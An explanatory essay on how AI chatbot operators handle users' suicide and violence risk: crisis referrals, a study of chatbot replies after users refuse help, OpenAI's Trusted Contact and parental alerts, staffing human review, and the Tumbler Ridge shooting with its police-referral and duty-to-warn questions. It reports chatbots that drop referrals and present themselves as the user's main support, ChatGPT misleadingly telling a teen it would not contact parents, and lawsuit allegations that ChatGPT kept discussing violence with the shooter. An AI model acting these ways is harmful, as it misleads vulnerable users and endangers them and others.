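People have understandable reasons not to call a crisis line. Participants in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how people experience chatbot refusals, found generic referrals dismissive, and one objected that 988 had checked their location. Other people fear that a call will lead to a forced stay in a psychiatric hospital. People with more severe symptoms also tend to be less willing to seek help, which psychologists call help negation.

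Operators should still show the notice, because doing so takes little effort and a few people may use it. But there is little evidence that it leads many people to get help, and the reports California requires won't provide much more, because operators have to count the notices they issue but not the calls that follow.

### When the user says no

If most people don't act on a referral, the chatbot's next reply matters more than the referral. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots reply after a refusal, using 2,550 scripted conversations across 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused every referral, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

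All 17 chatbots recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. After that, their responses had little in common. The table shows five of the chatbots.

| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Replies after a refusal that asked about safety | Recommended help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
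| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 11.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.0% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but almost never asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 usually dropped the referral after one refusal but asked about safety every time. What the user had disclosed made little difference to how long chatbots persisted. They continued through only 1.26 more refusals when the user stated an intention to act than when the user expressed a passive wish to be dead.

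The researchers compared these replies with gatekeeper training, which teaches ordinary people to ask someone about suicide, persuade them to accept help and connect them to it. Persuasion depends on finding out what is stopping the person from getting help, such as cost, fear of the police or a bad experience. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 2.0% asked what was stopping them.

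In all five available comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer one gave up sooner. It may not be worse, since nobody knows how much persistence is best. The researchers also tested the models without the operators' banners or instructions, and the simulated user never explained a refusal. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude as a product in March and found that it "holds firm" when users push back. That test involved earlier models, so the results may not conflict.

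When the user first disclosed suicidal thoughts, every chatbot in the audit did what SB 243 requires. Oregon's law will also require an additional intervention if the user continues to express such thoughts, and repeating the same hotline number ten times probably would not count as one.

### Ending the conversation or continuing it

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can itself do harm. When a safeguard activates, a chatbot that has been warm for an hour may switch to a script such as "I can't continue this conversation." To someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts, this can feel like rejection. It may leave them more isolated and less willing to trust the next source of help, which could increase the physical danger the refusal was meant to reduce. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) adds that operators refuse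 partly to avoid liability, and that a teenager who opens up for the first time and gets a stock referral may not try again.

Clinical practice gives this argument some support. Saltz and Leibowicz contrast a hotline number on a screen with a warm handoff, in which a clinician personally connects the patient to the next person who will help. They cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals. But this research doesn't show that a refusal makes anyone worse. The evidence for that comes largely from users' descriptions of how refusals feel.

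Continuing the conversation can also do harm. The mental health professionals in *Beyond the Single Turn* accepted that a referral might feel like abandonment but thought crisis support from a language model was riskier. The Raine family's complaint is about a chatbot that kept talking for months. Nepal and colleagues found that the chatbots that stopped recommending outside help soonest were the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. A user who gets what feels like enough support from a chatbot has less reason to call anyone else.

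The disagreement is about whether talking to a chatbot leads people towards human help or replaces it. In Ajmani and colleagues' survey, 38% of respondents then turned to a professional, friend or relative, but the survey had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have done so anyway. An experiment that varied the chatbot's response to a refusal and tracked what people did next would be more informative.

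A chatbot can withhold harmful detail and keep talking with the user while still referring them to help. It can also ask what makes calling difficult and say clearly what it can't do. None of the 17 chatbots in the audit reliably combined all of these.

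## Passing a case to reviewers, relatives and clinicians

How much escalation matters to the user depends on who is brought into the case, what that person learns and whether the user agreed beforehand. An operator's reviewer may read a whole conversation, while a relative may learn only that suicide came up. According to *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026), Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, sends the alert to the user's own therapist, who can also open the chat. Under China's draft measures, a person could take over the conversation.

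| Who receives the case | What they learn | The user's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewers | The flagged conversation and its context | Users opt in to alerts for relatives, but threats to others go to review regardless |
| An adult's trusted contact | That suicide came up in a concerning way | The user chooses the contact and can remove them |
| A teenager's linked parent | The kind of concern, with links to support | The teenager accepts the link, and alerts are then on by default |
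| A Grow Therapy client's therapist | The alert and the full conversation | The client uses the tool alongside therapy |

### Trusted Contact

Trusted Contact lets an adult ChatGPT user name one person whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk. OpenAI began rolling it out on May 7, 2026, according to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The user must set it up in advance by entering the contact's email address and, ideally, a phone number. The contact must also be an adult and has a week to accept the invitation. If they decline, the user can ask someone else. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds that the feature works only on personal accounts, so it doesn't cover shared workspaces such as those of companies and universities.

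Suppose the user in the first section, who wrote that everyone would be better off without them, had named their sister as a contact. If OpenAI's software found signs of a serious safety concern, ChatGPT would warn the user that it might notify her, and would suggest ways to start a conversation with her. The user could call her before anyone else did. They could presumably remove her as a contact too, since the settings always allow that.

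A small team of specially trained people then reviews the conversation, which OpenAI aims to finish within an hour. If the reviewers also see a possible serious concern, the user's contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. OpenAI's sample message names the user, says they discussed suicide in a way that may be serious, and asks the contact to reach out. It includes no part of the chat and warns that the software may have misread the conversation.

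The launch announcement describes the trigger as talk of self-harm, but the help page mentions only suicide, so it isn't clear whether someone who self-injures without wanting to die would qualify.

The short message protects the user's privacy, but the sister can't tell from it whether the user made a passing remark or described a plan for tonight. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises her to ask directly about suicide, which doesn't increase suicidal thoughts, and to call the emergency services if the danger seems immediate. It also says she isn't responsible for keeping the user safe. Each account can have only one contact, so if she is asleep or on a plane, the system has nobody else to try.

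### Alerts to parents

Trusted Contact builds on the alerts for parents that OpenAI introduced in September 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts. Either can unlink them later, but the parent is notified if the teenager does. When software flags a possible self-harm risk, a small team looks for signs of acute distress before OpenAI contacts the parent. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* states that parents can't read the chats.

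OpenAI's alerts to parents now cover more than self-harm. In July 2026 the company extended them to teenagers whose accounts it bans over violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). In August it added eating disorders.

Adults with a trusted contact get a warning before a reviewer reads their chat, but OpenAI's description of the parental alerts mentions no such warning for teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports a test in which ChatGPT said on a 16-year-old's account that it wouldn't contact parents, although a parent had linked to the account and alerts were on. The statement may be true of the chatbot itself, but a teenager would reasonably take it to mean that nobody would contact their parents.

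When OpenAI launched parental controls, it accepted that some alerts would be false alarms because it thought alerting a parent was better than staying silent (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). But even a correct alarm can do harm if it reaches the wrong parent. One of the institute's simulated teenagers, 14-year-old Amara, has an abusive father and writes that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Software that scores only suicide risk would treat her chat as urgent and alert him. A good reason to have a human reviewer is that they could see the father is part of the danger. California's SB 1119 also allows for this case by letting an operator give the child a helpline button instead of alerting a parent.

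### Uptake, speed and errors

An alert can help only if the user has linked someone to receive it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that OpenAI called adoption of Trusted Contact "good" but gave no figures. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen ChatGPT mention the feature. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't prompted to set it up, and when she asked about it in a voice chat, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work in voice chats, and that the chatbot may suggest enrolling when someone types about suicidal thoughts.

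It may be too late to ask users to choose a contact once an emergency has begun. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to everyone beforehand. In focus groups held by Now Matters Now, a suicide prevention non-profit, people with experience of suicidal thoughts also wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. She isn't sure a chatbot can get them past that belief.

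Parental alerts face a similar problem. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* warns that parental controls, particularly on social media, haven't helped most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

Between July and September 2026, the same institute, part of Common Sense Media, ran the most detailed public test of the alerts. On the new accounts, simulated teenagers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder for five minutes to an hour. The two longer tests each ran for weeks on a 13-year-old's account.

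| Test | Alerts | When they arrived |
|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new linked accounts | 0 | – |
| One linked account, 990 prompts, July to August | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure |
| One linked account, 450 prompts, August to September | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that most of this testing may have ended before its parental controls were fully active. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that a representative attributed the delay to identity checks, which stop a stranger from posing as a parent. Common Sense Media, which receives some funding from OpenAI,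 stood by its findings because some of the new accounts had been linked for longer, but it didn't say how many.

The delay could explain many of the missing alerts and perhaps the alert that took three hours, but not the one that took three days. The institute's explanation is that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. This is plausible, but two accounts are too few to establish it. Those accounts also sent hundreds of risky prompts, so they had many more chances to set off an alert. A reviewer who saw one 13-year-old describe a dozen clinical conditions in a few weeks might also have suspected a test.

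If the institute is right, monitoring is most likely to miss a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for months and then mentions suicide for the first time. An explicit first disclosure should be enough to send a case to a reviewer.

Neither of the two later alerts gave the time of the conversation, and OpenAI sent no second alert when the testers kept writing about the same subjects. A parent reading one couldn't have told whether the danger had passed or was still growing. The institute reports that mental health apps for teenagers responded to similar disclosures by phoning a parent within 15 minutes. Those services have far fewer users than ChatGPT, which makes phone calls easier to staff.

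OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many alerts it sends to relatives, how many flags its reviewers reject or what relatives find when they check, so nobody outside the company can tell how often the alerts are wrong. It has disclosed that it made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 and plans to publish regular reports from early 2027, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Similar counts for alerts to relatives would be at least as useful.

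### Grow Therapy's coaching tool

Grow Therapy's chatbot coaches people between therapy sessions. Scult and colleagues describe its first 352,649 conversations, over about ten months. Two language models receive each message at the same time. One writes the chatbot's reply, while the other checks the message for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence by a partner or a medical emergency.

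If the second model finds a milder concern, the coach checks whether the client is safe and offers resources. If it finds something like active suicidal thoughts, the system pauses the chat, displays the 988 crisis line and alerts the therapist through an online portal. The therapist then decides whether to restore access. Therapists can also switch the coach off for one client or all clients.

Unlike a reviewer or a relative, a therapist knows the client's history and can read what led to the alert. The therapist may recognize that a remark that would alarm a stranger is one the client makes every week, or that a mild remark is out of character.

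An alert in a portal doesn't help until the therapist opens it, and Scult and colleagues don't report how long that takes. A client whose chat stops at 3 a.m. may have only a hotline number until morning, unless they turn to a general-purpose chatbot. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think most clients understand the value of a supervised tool.

Clinicians who reviewed past conversations found that the monitor was also systematically sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources and interrupting their chats without good reason. This could happen because someone having a panic attack may write that they feel they are about to die. The company adjusted the thresholds, and the authors report that a later evaluation found fewer needless interruptions and no loss in detecting real danger.

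They give no figures for either result, although a higher threshold usually means more missed cases. The paper gives no error rates for the monitor. The closest figure is for a separate model that scores the quality of whole conversations. Clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in the conversations this model flagged as in the others, but that doesn't show how many people at risk the safety monitor missed. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research.

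The company's method of finding the mistake is more convincing than its account of the correction. Clinicians read only some of the conversations and prioritize those where the safety monitor stepped in, which lets them spot needless pauses. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations, where they may find cases the software missed.

### Why people can't review everything

Scult and colleagues argue that having a clinician check every reply from a mental health chatbot, as is sometimes proposed, could make the chatbot less safe. They cite vigilance research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. Better software makes the task harder, because errors become rarer and the reviewer's attention is more likely to lapse between them.

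A reviewer who spent six minutes on each conversation and worked six productive hours a shift would read 60 conversations a shift. If 0.15% of those conversations showed signs of suicidal planning, the share that OpenAI estimated for weekly users, the reviewer would see one about every 11 shifts. If they read only conversations flagged by the monitor described in the section on triggers, whose flags were right 12.5% of the time, they would see seven or eight a shift, which is often enough to hold their attention.

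Scult and colleagues call for people to investigate the cases that software flags and use what they learn to improve it, an arrangement known as human-on-the-loop oversight. If the software became nearly always right, reviewers might start approving its flags without reading the cases closely. An operator could test for this by adding known false alarms to the queue.

ChatGPT has too many users for human reviewers to read everything. By September 2026 it had more than a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. Spending six minutes on each user would take 100 million hours a week, or the work of about 3.3 million full-time reviewers.

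### Staffing a review team

Reviewing only flags is more realistic, but the number of staff still grows with the number of flags. At six minutes per flag, an operator with 10,000 flags a day would need 1,000 hours of review, or about 167 people working six productive hours each.

If 5% of the estimated 1.35 million ChatGPT users at risk each week had a trusted contact, and the software flagged each of them once with no false alarms, reviewers would receive nearly 10,000 cases a day. The low profile of Trusted Contact therefore happens to help OpenAI, because a small team can keep up only while few people enrol or the software passes on very few cases.

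The 167 people would cover one day. If each works five days a week, the operator needs about 234 to cover all seven, before allowing for holidays and illness. With a one-hour target, the night's flags also can't wait until morning. On average, 42 people would have to be reviewing at any moment, and if flags arrived at twice the average rate in the evening, that shift would need 83.

Covering additional languages takes more staff than their share of the flags suggests. A language with 1% of the flags would produce ten hours of work a day, which two or three people could handle over a week, but keeping one speaker available around the clock takes about six people. An operator could translate the chats instead, but the translation might lose idioms.

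Six minutes is also short. A reviewer reading 250 words a minute could read ten 150-word chatbot replies in that time, with none left to think. A conversation with 100 such replies would take an hour. Reviewers who see only an excerpt can work faster, but they may miss context, such as a sentence showing that a threat was a song lyric.

Clinical training would help reviewers judge severity, though it wouldn't make them agree. The psychologists in the Sword Health study often disagreed about when a risk began. A second reader for every case would make decisions more consistent but double the 167 to 334. OpenAI says its reviewers are specially trained but doesn't say they are clinicians. Most clinicians would be expensive to hire, and reviewing flags would take them away from patients.

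Reading flagged chats also affects the reviewers. Someone who reads 60 a day may see dozens of people describe the worst moment of their lives, usually without learning what happened to them. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a former reviewer who felt as if she read people's diaries for a living, and a tiny group at OpenAI that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages. The company was also late to start looking for these messages. Its investigators originally searched for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, not signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

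An operator can reduce the strain by giving reviewers shorter reading periods, counselling and rotation to other work. If reviewers read for four hours a shift instead of six, the team must grow from 167 to 250. Outsourcing is cheaper but has a poor record. Perrigo (2023) reports in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that workers in Kenya who helped make ChatGPT less toxic earned less than $2 an hour in difficult conditions.

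### The privacy objection

Many people tell a chatbot things because they expect no person to read them. Human review breaks that expectation. If 12.5% of flags are right, 8,750 of the 10,000 chats that reviewers read each day belong to users who aren't at risk. Reviewers may also look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, so a false flag can expose much more than one message.

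Few users seem to know that people may read their chats at all. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and rate ChatGPT's answers. Their job was to improve the model, not to help anyone at risk. They couldn't see usernames, and OpenAI tried to remove personal details but acknowledged that some sensitive ones got through. Someone who worked with the chats doubted that users knew people were reading them. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court that makes the company collecting the data responsible for telling users.

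OpenAI argues that software can detect a worrying phrase but miss what the user meant, so a person has to read the context. It says its safety reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. These rules reduce the risk of a leak, but they don't help a user who didn't want a stranger to read the chat.

Removing the reviewer can leave users with less privacy. If software alerted relatives or friends directly, every false flag would reach someone who knows the user and can't forget the message. A reviewer can dismiss a false flag before it goes any further. The reviewer may not need to know who the user is, since software can send the alert once the reviewer approves it.

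Consent addresses more of the objection. Users enrol themselves in Trusted Contact, and OpenAI promises not to send a chat for human review under the feature unless ChatGPT has first told the user that it may notify their contact. At Grow Therapy, only the client's therapist and designated quality staff can read a conversation, and the client already confides in the therapist.

The case is weaker for teenagers. They accept a link to a parent, perhaps because the parent insists, and ChatGPT may then tell them that it won't contact anyone. OpenAI could at least give them the same warning adults receive. Some would stop writing when they saw it, possibly before the reviewer had enough to judge the danger, but a teenager who is deciding what to confide should know who might find out.

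## When to tell the police

The police can do things that relatives and therapists can't, such as removing guns from a house. But a mistaken alert can send armed officers to the door of someone who was only writing a story. OpenAI had to weigh these possibilities in June 2025, after its software flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada for conversations about gun violence. The company banned the account without telling the police. On February 10, 2026, the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

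### What happened at Tumbler Ridge

Much of what is public about the decision comes from the Wall Street Journal's reporting, which The Decoder summarises in *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Van Rootselaar had described gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed alerting Canadian police, and some urged senior managers to do it, but the managers decided against it. A spokeswoman told the newspaper that the activity hadn't met OpenAI's threshold for a referral, which was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

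Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. She was 18 when she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack and passed on information about the second account once her name was public.

Victims' families, survivors and the province have sued OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) and NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) describe their allegations, which go well beyond what the company accepts. No court has ruled on the allegations.

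| | OpenAI's account | The Wall Street Journal's report | The plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flag | Software flagged the account and sent it to reviewers | The user described gun violence over several days | The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" |
| The decision | Reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning" | Some staff urged managers to contact the police | An investigations team recommended a referral, and the company rejected it twice |
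| The reason | The case fell below the threshold, and the company's image and valuation played no part | OpenAI gave its threshold as the reason | Concern for reputation and valuation influenced the decision |
| The second account | OpenAI found it after the attack | – | The user opened it on the same device, and ChatGPT kept discussing violence with her |

The most important dispute is over who wanted the referral. If the team that investigates threats recommended one and managers overruled it twice, the weak point was OpenAI's chain of command, not its monitor. A disagreement among a dozen employees, by contrast, might well be expected in a hard case. Internal messages could settle which happened if the lawsuit reaches the exchange of evidence.

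The ban also ended the conversations that reviewers knew about, and because OpenAI told nobody, no one else was watching Van Rootselaar's chats. If the second account came from the same device, a check for banned devices might have found it. After the shooting, OpenAI told Canadian officials that it was improving its detection of repeat offenders.

In June 2025 the company also had few people it could tell. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) quotes a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, describing the user as someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". ChatGPT didn't have alerts to parents until September 2025, and they didn't cover teenagers banned over violence until July 2026. Nobody can know whether an alert to her mother would have changed anything, but it would have given reviewers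 an option between a ban and a call to the police.

### How OpenAI changed its criteria

Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, that it had made its referral criteria more flexible. Reviewers could now treat violence as potentially imminent even if the user hadn't discussed the target, means and timing. The company said that under the new criteria it would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

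Someone who writes for days about attacking classmates, without naming a school or a date, might meet the new threshold but not the old one. The official wording has barely changed, though. In April 2026, OpenAI still described the test as an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Reviewers pass the more serious cases on for deeper investigation, which includes scoring the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

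Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote in the February letter that the company had improved its criteria "several months ago", according to Global News. That probably means before the shooting. OpenAI apparently didn't apply the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, although it says they would have led it to refer this one to the police. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March Solomon asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Any operator that loosens its criteria should reassess its recent bans without being asked.

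OpenAI appears to have released only one count of its referrals to the police, which was more than 200 for the third quarter of 2026. It has over a billion weekly users, so this is roughly one referral for every five million. The count doesn't include how many cases reviewers rejected, or what the police found when they followed up. Without that information, we can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few.

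### The lawsuits

The litigation had grown to 37 claims by early September 2026, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the newest 30, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The province filed its own suit in California on September 21. The suit alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel (2026), *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

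OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in Canada. In dozens of September motions, it said British Columbia's courts were best placed to judge questions about local policing, mental health treatment and gun rules (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

In early December, OpenAI filed a motion to dismiss that addressed the claims themselves. The company says ChatGPT declined more than 1,800 of Van Rootselaar's prompts and urged her to seek professional help in more than 500 messages. It also says more than 10,000 messages never mentioned the school or any plaintiff. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), drawing on a TechCrunch report, adds that she complained about ChatGPT's newer updates and said she would use another AI model. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

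These figures suggest that ChatGPT often behaved as intended, although they don't cover the prompts it answered. But a simple trigger could have caught a pattern of 1,800 refusals to one person. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether any of the refusals after the ban led to a human review. The 500 messages urging professional help resemble the repeated referrals in the Raine case, where the family says that no stronger intervention followed when the referrals didn't work.

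OpenAI also invokes users' First Amendment right to receive information and ideas. That argument applies more to what ChatGPT wrote to Van Rootselaar than to whether the company should have called the police. A hearing on the motion is scheduled for February 11, 2027.

### The argument for a duty to warn

The claim that OpenAI had to warn someone rests on four premises:

1. OpenAI knew about the danger.
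2. The threat was credible.
3. A warning would have helped.
4. OpenAI's relationship with its user gave it a duty to protect other people.

The company knew what was in the flagged conversations, because its staff discussed them. Its knowledge of the second account is much less certain. If software flags a message and nobody reads it, a court may not accept that the company knew about it. Basing liability on knowledge also has a practical drawback, because an operator could avoid liability by monitoring less. A court could reduce that incentive by asking what a careful operator should have known, but it would then have to decide how much monitoring a careful operator does.

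OpenAI's best point about credibility is that, as far as its reviewers could see, Van Rootselaar hadn't described a plan. Many people write about violence in fiction, in anger or out of curiosity, and attacks are so rare that most flags from even an accurate monitor would be false alarms. OpenAI makes a similar argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it couldn't have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

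The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI now says it would refer the account. This would normally be of limited use in an American court, because federal rules bar plaintiffs from using safety improvements a defendant made after the harm to prove negligence. But the rule may not protect OpenAI if it loosened its criteria before February 10.

Whether a warning would have helped depends on what the police would have done with it. Officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms from it, NPR reports. A referral would have reached people who already had reason to worry, and Canadian police can ask a court for a warrant to seize weapons from someone who may be dangerous. But the police already knew a good deal about her, and the attack still happened. The shooting came nearly eight months after the ban, and officers can't hold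 someone that long for describing violence to a chatbot. It is plausible that a warning would have helped, but the plaintiffs will need evidence from the police to show it.

The relationship is the hardest premise to establish, because in American law people generally have no duty to control someone else's behaviour or to warn others about it. The main exception for therapists comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

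In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim if they determine, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. That might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The court said that confidentiality mattered, but that its protection ended when the public was in danger.

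California has since narrowed the duty. In 1980 its Supreme Court declined to impose a duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. Under a later state law, therapists can be liable for failing to protect others only if a patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

OpenAI relies on this difference to argue that it has no "special duty to warn" like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens a readily identifiable person. A therapist accepts a patient, meets them repeatedly and is trained to judge danger, while OpenAI accepts almost anyone who signs up. OpenAI also says that none of Van Rootselaar's messages mentioned the school or any of the plaintiffs. If that is right, even a therapist might have had no duty to warn under California's rules.

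OpenAI is more like a therapist than it suggests. The company employs reviewers to assess threats, consults mental health experts and can cut off a user's access. People may also confide in ChatGPT much as they would in a therapist. A court might find that because OpenAI took on the job of spotting dangerous users, it had to do so with reasonable care. But that reasoning would expose companies that review threats to more liability than companies that don't.

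The plaintiffs may not need *Tarasoff*, because they also allege that ChatGPT encouraged Van Rootselaar and helped her prepare. Someone who contributes to a danger can owe a duty of care without any special relationship to the person who carries out the attack. If the court lets that claim proceed, the argument will be more about what the chatbot wrote than about whether OpenAI should have called the police.

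### What the law permits

American federal law generally lets an operator report a threat without requiring it to. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when communications companies can disclose what users write. In an emergency, however, a provider can give this content to a government agency if it believes in good faith that "danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay. This exception covers self-harm as well as threats to others.

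It fits a case like Tumbler Ridge poorly. An operator that sees a disturbing pattern but no sign of an imminent attack may doubt that there is an emergency. The Act's definition of a government agency also covers only American ones, so a company that wanted to send chats to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) might have to go through the FBI.

The Act may not apply to chatbots. OpenAI cited it when it asked Judge Corley to keep Van Rootselaar's chats sealed. On December 3 she found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act covers ChatGPT, and she ordered the release of much of the material, with guidance on weapons among the redactions. If the Act doesn't apply, the main limits on an operator's voluntary referrals to police are its own promises and other privacy laws.

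Canada's federal privacy law also lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The company must then promptly inform, in writing, the person whose information it disclosed. This notice is a reasonable courtesy to a suicidal user, but it could alert someone planning an attack to the investigation.

American online providers must report child sexual abuse images that they know about to a national clearinghouse. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, although it isn't settled how far this covers chatbots. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar that platforms like OpenAI were legally obliged to report credible threats of mass violence, but no general American law requires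 this.

### Canada's response

Canadian politicians soon pressed for a stricter duty to report. According to The Logic, Eby called for federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police and dismissed OpenAI's promised changes as "cold comfort". BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation if the company didn't change quickly.

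Two other proposals would rely less on the police. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urged ministers to bring chatbots under a new version of a bill that lapsed in January 2025. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argued that operators should disclose more about their practices instead of reporting more users. None of these ideas was law by early March 2026.

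The main risk of mandatory reporting is that it would penalize operators for failing to report a user but not for reporting one by mistake. Operators would then have the same reason to over-report users to the police as they have to overuse crisis notices in California, but a mistaken police report could do far more damage than an unnecessary notice.

Transparency alone wouldn't ensure that companies report dangerous users, since OpenAI could have published its old threshold and still not called the police. A narrower rule would require managers to keep a written record, open to a regulator, whenever they reject their own investigators' recommendation to refer a user to the police. If the plaintiffs are right, the process failed at that step. The rule would also produce very few police reports about people who aren't dangerous.

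### False alarms in earlier systems

American schools have the longest experience with software that monitors young people's writing and alerts adults. Companies such as Gaggle scan students' school accounts for signs of violence, self-harm and bullying, and report serious cases to school officials or sometimes the police.

In 2025 the Associated Press obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle's software had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. Officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 alerts about homework. About a third deserved attention, which is a respectable share for a rare problem. But the investigation also described a 13-year-old in Tennessee who spent a night in a cell after the software flagged an offensive joke. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospital admissions for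 psychiatric assessment. The records don't show how many of these students were better off for it.

Police contact isn't unusual at schools with monitoring. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, 44% of teachers at these schools said officers had contacted at least one student because of a flag. Schools have an advantage over chatbot operators, because a counsellor who knows the student can talk to them before anyone calls the police.

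Facebook's experience is closer in scale to chatbot monitoring. From 2017 the company used software to find posts and live videos that suggested suicide risk, and trained reviewers decided which cases to pass to emergency services. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2018 that the system had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. Facebook didn't publish how many of them were at risk or what happened to them, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the system saved lives.

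The New York Times examined several of the resulting police reports that year. In one, an Ohio officer found a woman whom Facebook had reported. She denied having suicidal thoughts, but the officer told her that she had to go to hospital, either voluntarily or in custody. She may have been hiding her intentions, as people in danger sometimes do, but her denial had little effect once officers had the alert.

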